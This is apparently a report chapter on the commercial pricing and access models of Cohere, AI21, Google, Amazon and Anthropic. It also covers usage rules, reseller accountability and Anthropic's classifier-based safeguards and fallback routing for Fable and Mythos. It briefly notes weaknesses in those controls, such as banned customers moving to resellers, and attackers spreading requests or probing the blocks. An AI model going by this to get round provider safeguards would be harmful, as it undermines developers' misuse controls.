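A Rerank search is one query with up to 100 documents. If a document and the query together exceed 4,096 tokens, Cohere splits the document and counts each piece separately. A search therefore cost 0.2 cents whether it covered 100 notes of 100 tokens each or 100 reports of 4,000 tokens each. Putting the reports' 400,000 tokens through Command R would have cost 20 cents for the input alone. A customer could use Rerank to pick out the best few documents and pay the higher token price only for those.

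Cohere still charges for Rerank per search, and for text generation it still doesn't bill for tokens it adds itself. In Cohere's example, this cuts the billed input from 7,596 tokens to 6,772 and the billed output by more than half. At the 2024 rates for Command R+, the request would cost 2.4 cents instead of 3.2, a discount of about a quarter that doesn't show in the listed rates.

In 2024, new customers got a free trial key that had low limits and did not allow commercial use. To launch a product, they had to fill in an application form for a production key.

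### The 2022 joint principles

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 published joint recommendations for language model providers in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They asked providers to publish rules against uses that cause material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing. They also said the rules should name areas where uses need extra scrutiny and prohibit high-risk uses, such as classifying people by race or other protected characteristics.

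The companies said providers should then build systems to enforce these rules, and suggested rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity. OpenAI was running GPT-3 in much the same way at the time.

The other recommendations dealt mostly with unintended harm. Providers should evaluate their models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data and document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. They should publish what they learned about misuse. They should treat the people in their supply chain with respect, for instance by letting workers who review a model's output opt out of a task.

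The companies called the principles preliminary and set up no auditor, deadline or penalty to enforce them. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported the principles in statements but did not promise to follow them. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, praised the principles as a first step and called for input from more people in universities, industry and civil society.

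The companies wrote only that enforcement "may include" the measures they listed, so OpenAI did not break the principles when it stopped requiring approval of applications five months later.

Liang's centre later provided a partial outside check through its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), AI21 earned a point for stating that it had trained Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published such a number, but not whether it catches spammers, which was the harder part of what the principles asked for.

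### Jamba and the end of AI21's model business

AI21 raised $208 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The next year it began releasing weights, with a series of models called Jamba. These combined the transformer with Mamba, a newer design that needs less computing for long inputs. According to *Long Context Gets Up to Speed*, Jamba 1.5 accepted up to 256,000 tokens, and its weights were free to users with annual recurring revenue under $50 million. AI21 kept selling API access, and Google and Microsoft also offered Jamba 1.5 on their cloud platforms.

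The revenue limit let a start-up run Jamba for free, while a large bank had to make a deal with AI21 or pay for access. AI21 was targeting large companies, so the free users were mostly those least likely to pay.

By 2025 AI21 Labs was putting its best people on Maestro, a system that helps businesses coordinate language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Maestro did not depend on AI21's own models, and in August 2025 the company added three from the French developer Mistral (AI21 Labs, 2025).

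AI21 was looking for a buyer by December 2025. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* reported that advanced talks with Nvidia, at a valuation of $2 billion to $3 billion, had failed. In May 2026 AI21 laid off 110 of its 180 employees and halted development of Jamba, leaving Maestro as effectively its only active product. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the cloud company Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team. AI21 denied that it had been sold and called the arrangement a commercial partnership in which Nebius would add Maestro to its cloud.

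AI21 has never disclosed its revenue. Industry estimates put it below $50 million a year for several years, while Mistral and Cohere reached annualised revenue of about $400 million and $200 million respectively.

AI21 blamed some of its difficulty raising money on the war in Israel. It also said that investment talks had turned into sale talks, which caused delays. It defended its strategy of building specialised systems for industries that need reliable answers, rather than one model for everybody. People close to the company told Calcalist that they had understood two years earlier that language models had limits and that agents were the future.

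Critics thought Shashua had tried to educate the market instead of adapting to it. Calcalist itself blamed high spending in preparation for a breakthrough that never came, and a lack of focus, since AI21 also ran a consumer writing assistant, Wordtune, until 2025. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* emphasized the company's limited funding. AI21 had raised at most $700 million, compared with $63 billion for OpenAI and $46 billion for Anthropic, and could not get the billions of dollars a year that larger models would need.

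A shortage of money convincingly explains why AI21 fell behind OpenAI. It explains less well why AI21 fell behind Cohere, which also sold to businesses and had far less money than the leaders. Lack of focus is a better explanation for that gap, but there is too little public evidence to be sure.

### Cohere's move to private deployment

Cohere released weights for several years before it let businesses use them freely. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) described Command A, from March 2025, as open weights but "very much not open source", because its licence prohibited commercial use. Companies had to buy a licence or use the paid API, as Willison noted of a later version. The European Open Source AI Index's *Command A* lists an acceptable use policy for another version, and a licence agreement that users had to sign before downloading it. Researchers could study the model for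 free, and businesses could try it before paying.

Cohere mainly offered these businesses private deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own servers or in its own cloud account. A hospital or bank can then use the model without sending its records to another company. This works only if the customer can afford the hardware. Cohere advertised that Command A needed only two GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while other models typically needed as many as 32.

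On 20 May 2026 Cohere released Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights that uses 25 billion of them for each token. Cohere's model page lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model, including for profit. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations with first full Apache 2.0* reported that this was the company's first full Apache 2.0 release. That July, Cohere signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, pointed out that Anthropic had not signed.

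Cohere has not opened every model it has released since then. North Small Translate, a later translation model of the same size, is free to download only for non-commercial use. Cohere announced its newest search models, Embed 5 and Rerank 5, for use through APIs and in private deployments, with no public download.

### What Command A+ costs

Cohere does not publish a token price for Command A+ on its model page. Customers can use it free up to 20 requests a minute and 1,000 calls a month, according to Cohere's *Different Types of API Keys and Rate Limits* as of November 2026. Beyond that, they must contact the sales team or rent dedicated servers. The same limits apply to Command A Reasoning, Command A Translate and Command A Vision. The original Command A and the older Command R models still allow 500 requests a minute without contacting sales, as does North Mini Code, a small coding model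 from 2026.

Price-comparison sites differ on how Command A+ is priced. CostBench's *All Cohere API Plans & Pricing* (2026) found in July that Cohere labelled its remaining public token prices as legacy rates and referred customers for current Command models to its sales team. ModelCompare lists Command A+ at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but these prices do not appear on Cohere's model page. Cohere's general pricing guide still describes Command A+ as priced per token. The company may quote token rates privately, or the guide may be out of date.

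Cohere does publish prices for its dedicated servers, a service called Model Vault that runs the model on hardware reserved for one customer. In August 2026, Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* listed Command A+ at $57.50 an hour for each running copy, typically with a waiting list.

This suits steady, heavy use. At Command R+'s legacy rates of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 6 cents. A customer renting a copy of Command A+ would have to send about 960 such requests every hour to match that cost per request, assuming one copy could handle them. As with OpenAI's reserved capacity, the customer also pays for hours with little or no use, unless it pauses the model.

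By December 2026, Cohere was charging for Model Vault by the GPU-hour. It also hosted other developers' open models on the service, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Cohere can therefore earn money from a customer who prefers a rival's model.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere's new strategy also relies on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or company can control without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Political tension with Washington gave Cohere another way to compete.

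In April 2026, Cohere announced a plan to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds custom models for regulated industries. Many of Aleph Alpha's customers are public bodies in the European Union. Schwarz Group, a German retailer with its own cloud business, promised $600 million in funding and will sell the combined company's AI as a hosted service, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026).

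The companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September but still needed regulators' approval. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives Cohere's 2025 revenue as $240 million. The merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

In October, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that it hoped would reach C$7 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the Canadian government had agreed to put in up to US$1.14 billion. Cohere said that its annual recurring revenue had grown by more than 165% in the year to September and that its customers had increased twentyfold, to 300. That implies only about 15 customers a year earlier. Either those few contracts were very large, or Cohere doesn't count ordinary API accounts as customers.

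### Selling tokens without a leading model

AI21 matched GPT-3 in 2021 but earned little from its models. Customers can switch between APIs fairly easily, so a seller whose model is only as good as the others needs a lower price or some other advantage. Cheap open-weight models from China have since made it harder to compete on price.

Cohere found its advantage in privacy, custom work and independence from the United States. Its revenue suggests that a developer can do well without the best model, at least while governments and large companies will pay for those things. Cohere does not publish its revenue by product, so it is hard to tell whether token sales alone could have supported the company. The free weights may bring in customers who later pay for support or hosting, but how much they contributed is unclear because demand for sovereign AI was growing at the same time.

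### Usage controls after the weights are out

The three companies hoped in 2022 that their principles would be useful for open-source releases as well as APIs. The advice on testing models and documenting weaknesses carries over well. Most of the enforcement measures do not, because they require the provider to run the model or at least see how people use it. Cohere now offers the same model in ways that leave it with very different amounts of control:

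| How the customer gets Command A+ | Do Cohere's usage rules apply? | Can Cohere see the prompts? | Can Cohere stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's shared API | Yes | Yes | Yes, by closing the account |
| Encrypted Model Vault | Yes, by contract | No | Yes, by ending the service |
| Customer's own servers, under a contract | Yes, by contract | No | Mainly through the contract |
| Apache 2.0 download | No | No | No |

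Cohere gives up some monitoring of its models even while it keeps the weights. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see the text in the encrypted version of Model Vault. Cohere also advertises the absence of rate limits. Most of its customers run its models in their own environments, where Cohere has no access to their prompts. The privacy these customers pay for rules out the kind of monitoring that exposed the misuse of AI Dungeon in 2021.

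A contract still has some value for safety. Cohere knows who the customer is, can refuse a suspicious one and can take legal action over a breach if it discovers one. With the Apache download, it doesn't know who has the model and can't insist on safeguards such as watermarks, which are hidden patterns that help identify text as AI-generated. Cohere serves only watermarked versions of supported text models in its European vaults, but someone running their own copy could probably leave the watermark out.

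As with GPT-3, the value of these controls depends on what other models people can get. Command A+ was not the most capable model available, and other developers had already released strong open-weight models. Publishing its weights therefore probably added little risk, and keeping it closed would have earned little money for much the same reason. A developer with a clear lead would add more risk and give up more revenue by publishing its model.

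Customers benefit when a developer can't withdraw a model they have downloaded. On 4 April 2026 Cohere retired five older models from its API, and software that still requested them stopped getting answers. When AI21 halted development of Jamba the next month, a company that had downloaded it could keep using it, though it could no longer expect improvements.

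## Google and Amazon: token access sold by cloud companies

Google and Amazon were already among the largest sellers of cloud computing when they began selling access to language models by the token. They own huge data centres and design some of their own chips, and they earn money when customers run almost any model on their clouds, including a rival's. Google has kept the weights of its leading models private. Amazon did too until 1 December 2026, when it published the weights of a new model called Ergo.

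### From the PaLM API to Gemini 4

In March 2023 Google announced an API for PaLM, its main language model at the time. Developers could use a simple version for experiments or go through Vertex AI, a service for companies that used Google's cloud. That December, Google opened PaLM's successor, Gemini, to developers in the same two ways. The simple version is now the Gemini API, and Google's enterprise service is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

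Vertex AI originally charged by the character instead of the token. In December 2023, Google announced rates for Gemini Pro of $0.00025 per thousand characters of input and $0.0005 per thousand characters of output, or roughly $1 and $2 per million tokens at four characters per token. Customers could predict their bills without knowing how the model splits text into tokens. But the amount of computing depends on the number of tokens, and a thousand characters of Chinese normally contain many more tokens than the same length of English, so Google did more computing for the same money when the text was Chinese. It now charges for text by the token on both routes.

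Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* give these standard rates per million tokens for December 2026:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |

The law firm with the long contract would pay 19.6 cents for its request on Carbon, exactly half of its bill for GPT-6.2 Astra if both models split the text into the same number of tokens. In November it would have paid 9.8 cents. Google doubled the prices of Argon and Carbon on 1 December (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). It had labelled the lower rates introductory from the start, but API customers had only three weeks to use Carbon at the low price because Google didn't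 open it to them until 10 November.

Google charges half the standard rate for batch work, as OpenAI does, and 1.8 times the standard rate for priority processing. On its enterprise service, Google adds 10% if the customer doesn't use its global pool of servers.

Unlike Cohere, Google bills for every token the model processes on Carbon and Neon, including hidden instructions for using a search tool. Google's enterprise service normally charges nothing for a failed request, but since 13 November it has charged for answers of more than 32,000 tokens that time out. Gemini 4 models can write up to a million tokens in one answer, which would cost $20 on Carbon, so not charging for a long answer that fails could be expensive for Google.

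The enterprise list also has "Cyber Permissive" versions of Argon and Carbon, presumably for security specialists whose work the ordinary safeguards would block. These versions did not qualify for the introductory discount, but their list prices are now the same as those of the ordinary versions, so at those prices Google no longer earns more per token for relaxing its safeguards.

### The surcharge for long prompts

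Before Gemini 4, Google charged more for long prompts on its Pro models. Google's earlier price list sets the threshold at 200,000 tokens:

| Model | Input / output, prompt up to 200,000 tokens | Input / output, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 / $10 | $2.50 / $15 |
| Third-generation Gemini Pro | $2 / $12 | $4 / $18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $4 / $20 |

Long prompts use more chip memory and time, and a surcharge recovers some of that cost. As with OpenAI's surcharge, the bill jumps as soon as the prompt passes the threshold.

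Carbon has no surcharge for long prompts because Google in effect charges the old long-prompt price for prompts of any length. A request with 300,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $1.30 on Carbon and $1.29 on the third-generation Pro model. With 100,000 input tokens, the same request costs $0.50 on Carbon and $0.26 on the Pro model. Someone who mostly sends short prompts therefore pays nearly double for the newer model.

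Google's cheaper models have become more expensive too. Google once listed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs 30 cents and $2.50. The newer models are more capable and may need fewer attempts at a task, so we can't tell from these rates alone whether the same task now costs more.

### Free and paid use of the Gemini API

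Google is unusual in giving away a lot of API use. It gets customers' text in return:

| | Free tier | Paid tier |
|---|---|---|
| Price of tokens | Nothing | Listed rates |
| Models | Some, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not Carbon or Neon | All |
| Rate limits | Lower, and different for each model | Higher, and rising with the account's tier |
| Google may use content to improve its products | Yes | No |

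For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the difference in data use between the free and paid tiers may matter more than the difference in price. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs about 9 cents on the paid tier, at introductory rates that end on 31 December 2026. A company that tests a customer-service tool on the free tier avoids that charge but allows Google to use its customers' letters.

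Google caps what paying customers can spend and raises the cap as they build a payment history. According to a copy of Google's billing page at Tech Dev Notes (2026), in June 2026 a customer who linked a billing account entered Tier 1, which had a cap of $250. A customer who had paid $100 and waited three days after the first payment could move to Tier 2, which had a cap of $2,000. Tier 3 required $1,000 in payments and 30 days, and its caps ran from $20,000 to over $100,000.

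At December prices, $250 buys about 1,275 of the law firm's requests on Carbon. That is plenty for testing a product but very little for running a large one. The waiting periods also slow down anyone who opens an account to misuse it or to collect answers in bulk, at least until they open several accounts.

### Amazon's shop

In April 2023, Amazon announced Bedrock, a single service that would give customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), access to models from several developers. The first sellers included AI21 and Anthropic, and Amazon also offered its own models, called Titan. Titan did not establish Amazon as a leading developer. *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan* (Goldman, 2024) described nearly two years of speculation about when, or even if, the company would launch a competitor to the best-known models.

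Amazon launched that competitor, Nova, in December 2024 and sold it mainly on price. Fortune (2024) reported Amazon's claim that the models were at least 75% cheaper than comparable models on Amazon's servers. Launch rates ranged from 3.5 cents per million input tokens and 14 cents per million output tokens for Nova Micro, the smallest model, to 80 cents and $3.20 for Nova Pro. Amazon (2025) announced four more models a year later under the name Nova 2, so the launch rates don't show what a new customer pays in December 2026.

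Meanwhile, Amazon kept adding other companies' models. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* reported a total of nearly 100 models, with additions from Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and several Chinese developers. Amazon also added Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from its cloud rival Google.

Bedrock customers can buy tokens on demand with no commitment or, for some models, reserve capacity in advance as OpenAI's customers can.

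### What GPT-6 Astra costs at Amazon

Amazon's price card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how resale works. Amazon has sold the model since 8 September 2026 at these rates per million tokens:

| Where Amazon may process the request | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the world | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Within one region or geographic area | $11.00 | $1.10 | $55.00 |

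The law firm's request would cost 53 cents with global routing and 58 cents within a region.

Amazon charges the same $10 input rate as OpenAI, the same 10% surcharge for regional processing and the same higher rates above 272,000 tokens. Amazon presumably keeps part of the $10 or charges OpenAI for the computing, but the price card doesn't show a split.

Customers who already use AWS can buy GPT-6 Astra there at the same price and keep their existing account and billing arrangements. Amazon also says it won't retire the model before 8 September 2027. But it offers fewer purchasing options, selling the model only at its standard, on-demand tier, with no reserved capacity and no priority or discounted "flex" processing.

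The regional option is also available in fewer places than the price card suggests. In December 2026, Amazon offered single-region service for the model only in Oregon, and the wider geographic option only to North American customers. Customers in Frankfurt, Ireland or London could use only global routing, which Amazon recommends for those with no rules about where their data goes. A German hospital with such rules couldn't meet them by paying the extra 10%.

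Amazon's rate limits can also surprise customers. On its main service, an output token costs five times as much as an input token but counts as ten tokens towards the customer's per-minute limit. A request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens therefore counts as 70,000, and a customer with a limit of a million tokens per minute could send only 14 such requests each minute.

### Who is responsible when one company sells another's model

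Google trains and runs Gemini, watches for misuse and bills customers. When a cloud company resells another company's model, the two divide these jobs. Someone who buys GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock opens an AWS account, gets an Amazon API key and pays Amazon. The customer's program can still use OpenAI's software library, but it sends text to an Amazon address.

| Job | Bought from OpenAI | Bought through Bedrock |
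|---|---|---|
| Issuing keys and bills | OpenAI | Amazon |
| Setting rate limits | OpenAI | Amazon |
| Keeping logs | OpenAI, for up to 30 days by default | Not explained on the model's page |
| Running filters outside the model | OpenAI | Not explained on the model's page |
| Closing an account for misuse | OpenAI | Amazon controls the account; OpenAI's role is not explained |

According to Amazon's documentation in 2025, Bedrock did not store customers' prompts and answers by default, or pass them to the model's developer. Amazon ran automated checks for violations of its own rules and the developer's, with no human review of the text. If it found a possible violation, Amazon could ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access if it didn't get a satisfactory one.

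Under the 2025 terms, the model's developer could not see how people were misusing the model, even though it knew the model best. If AI Dungeon had bought GPT-3 through a reseller on those terms, OpenAI would have had to rely on the reseller to notice what players were writing. Amazon may since have agreed different terms for particular models, and the next section covers the retention rules for Claude.

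Similarly, some safeguards come with the model and others depend on who runs it. A model that OpenAI has trained to refuse certain requests will usually refuse them on anyone's servers. A separate classifier that scans requests works only if the company running the model also runs that classifier, or one as good. A reseller can add its own classifier, as Microsoft does on Azure, but two sellers of the same model may then block different things. A customer who compared only the models' names and prices would not see this difference, and neither would a researcher who tested only one of the two services.

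Bans are harder to enforce when several companies sell the same model. Amazon's published set-up steps for GPT-6 Astra go straight from opening an AWS account to creating a key. They do not mention the identity check that OpenAI requires for some of its models, or whether Amazon refuses customers OpenAI has banned. Those customers might try Amazon next. Customers who want to copy a model are a particular problem because they can spread their requests across sellers so that no seller sees the full pattern.

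The customer is the first to answer for misuse. Amazon's page links to an end-user licence agreement for GPT-6 Astra, so a customer has to follow those terms as well as Amazon's own. How OpenAI and Amazon share the blame, or the cost of a lawsuit, depends on a contract between them that outsiders can't read, so outsiders can't hold either company to its share of the duties. Publicly stating who monitors each model and who gets told about a ban would fix much of this problem without revealing any prices.

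### Nova Forge and Ergo

Amazon kept Nova's weights private for two years, but in December 2025 it began selling access that fell between an API and a download. With Nova Forge, customers get checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. They can continue training from a checkpoint on a mix of their own data and data that Amazon has selected. Amazon argued that this was better than adapting an open-weight model, because further training without the model's original data may damage basic abilities such as following instructions.

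A year later Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and is built for programming and other long tasks. Customers can use it on Bedrock or download the weights (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

Amazon (2026) said customers wanted control over their AI, including the ability to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had also asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. The point about customising seems to conflict with Amazon's argument for Nova Forge, though both can be right if most customers need only small changes.

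Ergo is good but not the best. On Amazon's private test of software tasks, it solved 65.4%, ahead of the strongest Chinese open-weight model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 58.6%. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. But Ergo beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a public programming test, so how it compares with other models depends a lot on the task.

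Ergo is also quick and fairly cheap to run, averaging 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on the private software test, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether selling computing changes the case for closed models

A company that sells only models loses most of its income if it publishes the weights and customers run them elsewhere. A cloud company can still charge for the computing. Suppose it makes a profit of *m* per million tokens on the model and *c* on the computing, and sells *Q* million tokens while the model is closed. After it publishes the weights, competition pushes *m* towards zero, total use changes to *R*, and the company hosts a share *s* of it. Publishing then pays if:

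**s × R × c > Q × (m + c)**

If the model and the computing earn equal profits and the company keeps half of the hosting, use must more than quadruple for publishing to pay. If the model earned only a tenth as much as the computing, use must grow to just over 2.2 times its earlier level. A developer with no computing to sell has a *c* of zero, so publishing never pays through hosting, though it might still attract customers for support or custom work, as Cohere hopes.

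Amazon's situation fits the favourable case fairly well. Ergo trails the leading models, so Amazon couldn't charge much extra for it, and few customers can easily run it themselves. At one byte per weight, the weights alone take up 1.1 terabytes, so holding them would take 14 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Amazon also optimised the model for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's view that it was a little unclear how easy it would initially be to run Ergo elsewhere.

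The launch also promoted Amazon's hardware. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) described Ergo and a new chip system as a joint bet on cheaper AI. Ergo generates 2,200 tokens per second on that system, compared with just over 400 on the standard Bedrock service. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's model and chip work, told the company's annual conference that Amazon would also adapt other models to the system, including its partners' models. If that works, Amazon will benefit when an open model becomes popular, even if a competitor made it.

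The cloud business may not fully explain the decision. Amazon was already a cloud company in 2024, when it kept Nova, an unexceptional model, closed. Google also sells computing and makes its own chips, but it gives away only its smaller Gemma models. Cohere has no cloud business on that scale, yet it published Command A+ months before Ergo. In 2026, Amazon and Cohere both have models behind the leaders and customers who can download strong Chinese ones for free. That competitive position probably gave Amazon its reason to publish, and owning data centres probably made publishing cheaper.

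Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, saw the conference as a sign that Amazon still wants to be more than a supplier of infrastructure. Both Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so they benefit when customers pay a premium for Claude. When a customer moves from Claude to Ergo on Bedrock, Amazon no longer has to share the revenue, but its investment in Anthropic may lose value.

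None of these incentives depends much on safety. A cloud company with a leading model has a strong commercial reason to keep it closed, and structured access is a by-product. If the company loses its lead, it loses much of that reason, regardless of what the model can do. Amazon can still suspend a Bedrock customer who misuses Ergo, but that customer can now download the weights and run them on computers rented from another company.

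## Anthropic's Fable and Mythos: one model sold under two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold its most capable model as two products. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, but if its safeguards flag a request about hacking or biology, a weaker model normally answers instead. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic sells it only to customers it has approved. This would not work if Anthropic published the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without Fable's safeguards.

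### Anthropic's prices up to May 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it began selling its Claude models through an API in March 2023. It first charged per million characters, with separate rates for input and output. It later switched to charging by the token and settled on three model sizes: Haiku (the cheapest), Sonnet and Opus.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives these rates per million tokens for 27 May 2026, including older models that were still on the list:

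| Size | Older versions, input / output | Newest version, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | $15 / $75 (Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.1) | $5 / $25 (Opus 4.8) |
| Sonnet | $3 / $15 (Claude 3 Sonnet) | $3 / $15 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Haiku | $0.80 / $4 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | $1 / $5 (Haiku 4.5) |

Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds with version 4.5 and raised the price of Haiku by a quarter. Opus went from costing about 19 times as much as Haiku to costing five times as much.

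Anthropic charged a tenth of the input rate for cached text and half price for batch work. For Sonnet 4, it doubled the input rate on requests that used the model's million-token window, but starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it charged the same rate for requests of any length. Opus 4.8 cost the same through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as from Anthropic. The law firm's contract question would have cost 26.5 cents.

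### Two products from one model

In April 2026 Anthropic added a tier above Opus, with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to people who defend important software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 150.

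On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was twice the price of Opus and less than half that of the preview. Apart from a forced withdrawal later that month, Anthropic has sold the pair ever since. It released version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both 5.2 models cost $8 for input and $40 for output, so approved customers pay nothing extra for fewer safeguards.

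Mythos customers can have different permissions. At the June launch, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its Glasswing partners. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers, while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards in place for them.

Anthropic argued that Fable's higher price was misleading because a better model could finish a whole task for less, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. That argument weakened when Anthropic launched Opus 5 that summer at half Fable 5's price. On a programming test called CursorBench, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5.2 beats the newer Opus 5.5 on most tests in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but the company recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

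### What happens to a flagged request

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each request and can stop Fable from answering. They check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a block even if the customer's question is harmless.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check for Opus 5. On every request, a probe (a simple detector) reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe flags a request, a second model examines the input and output. The first stage probably adds little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway, and the more computationally intensive second stage runs only on flagged requests. Fable's classifiers may work the same way.

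The next step depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives these rules for Fable 5.2:

| Flagged subject | Which model answers | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology with both good and harmful uses, such as virology or drug design | Opus 5 | Yes |
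| Some work on building leading language models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Attempts to extract Fable's reasoning | None | Yes |

Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and subject, so the requests Fable blocks go to different models. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous than Fable in that subject. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity blocks. The requests Opus 5 blocks also go to Opus 4.8.

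Anthropic's apps make the switch automatically, notify the user and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. API customers have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns an empty answer marked as a refusal, along with the subject that triggered the block. This response doesn't count as an error, so a program that checks only for errors might show its user a blank screen.

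Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1, describes three ways to get an answer from another model:

- The customer can ask Anthropic's servers to retry automatically, either on the model Anthropic recommends or on up to three that the customer names. This works on Anthropic's own API and on one version of its service at Google Cloud.
- Anthropic's software library can retry from the customer's side, on any cloud platform.
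- The customer can write the retry code.

Customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock must therefore use the second or third option. They also need room within their rate limit on the weaker model. With automatic retries, if a customer has reached that limit, Anthropic returns the refusal instead of an answer. The refused request still counts towards the customer's limit on Fable.

Once a conversation has switched to the weaker model, Anthropic tries to send later messages straight to that model for about an hour. This saves the customer from paying for a Fable attempt that the classifier would probably block again.

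### Which rate applies

Anthropic charges for each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. If a request to Fable is blocked and Opus answers instead, the customer pays Opus rates for the answer and may also have to pay for the blocked attempt.

Suppose a customer sends 100,000 tokens with no caching and gets an answer of 5,000 tokens. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25 per million tokens in May 2026, and Opus 5 launched at the same rates. If all the models count the tokens the same way, the bills are:

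| What happens | Fable 5.2 charge | Opus charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $1.00 | None | $1.00 |
| Cybersecurity block before any output | None | $0.625 | $0.625 |
| Biology block before any output | $0.80 | $0.625 | $1.425 |
| Block after 2,000 tokens of output, and Opus starts again | $0.88 | $0.625 | $1.505 |
| Block for extracting reasoning, before any output | $0.80 | None | $0.80 |

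A biologist with a harmless question can therefore pay 43% more for an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it charges only in the categories where it measured few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier blocks) as of September 2026.

The charge does little to deter well-funded attackers. A million test requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $8,000, which might stop an amateur but not a government.

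Anthropic refunds one cost of switching models. Each model has its own cache, so a customer who switches has to pay to write the stored text again. For 80,000 stored tokens, writing to Opus 4.8's cache costs 50 cents and reading from it costs 4 cents. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that lets the customer pay as if the conversation had always been on Opus. The credit is automatic with the first two methods of retrying. Customers who write their own retry code have five minutes to claim it.

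### How well the blocks work

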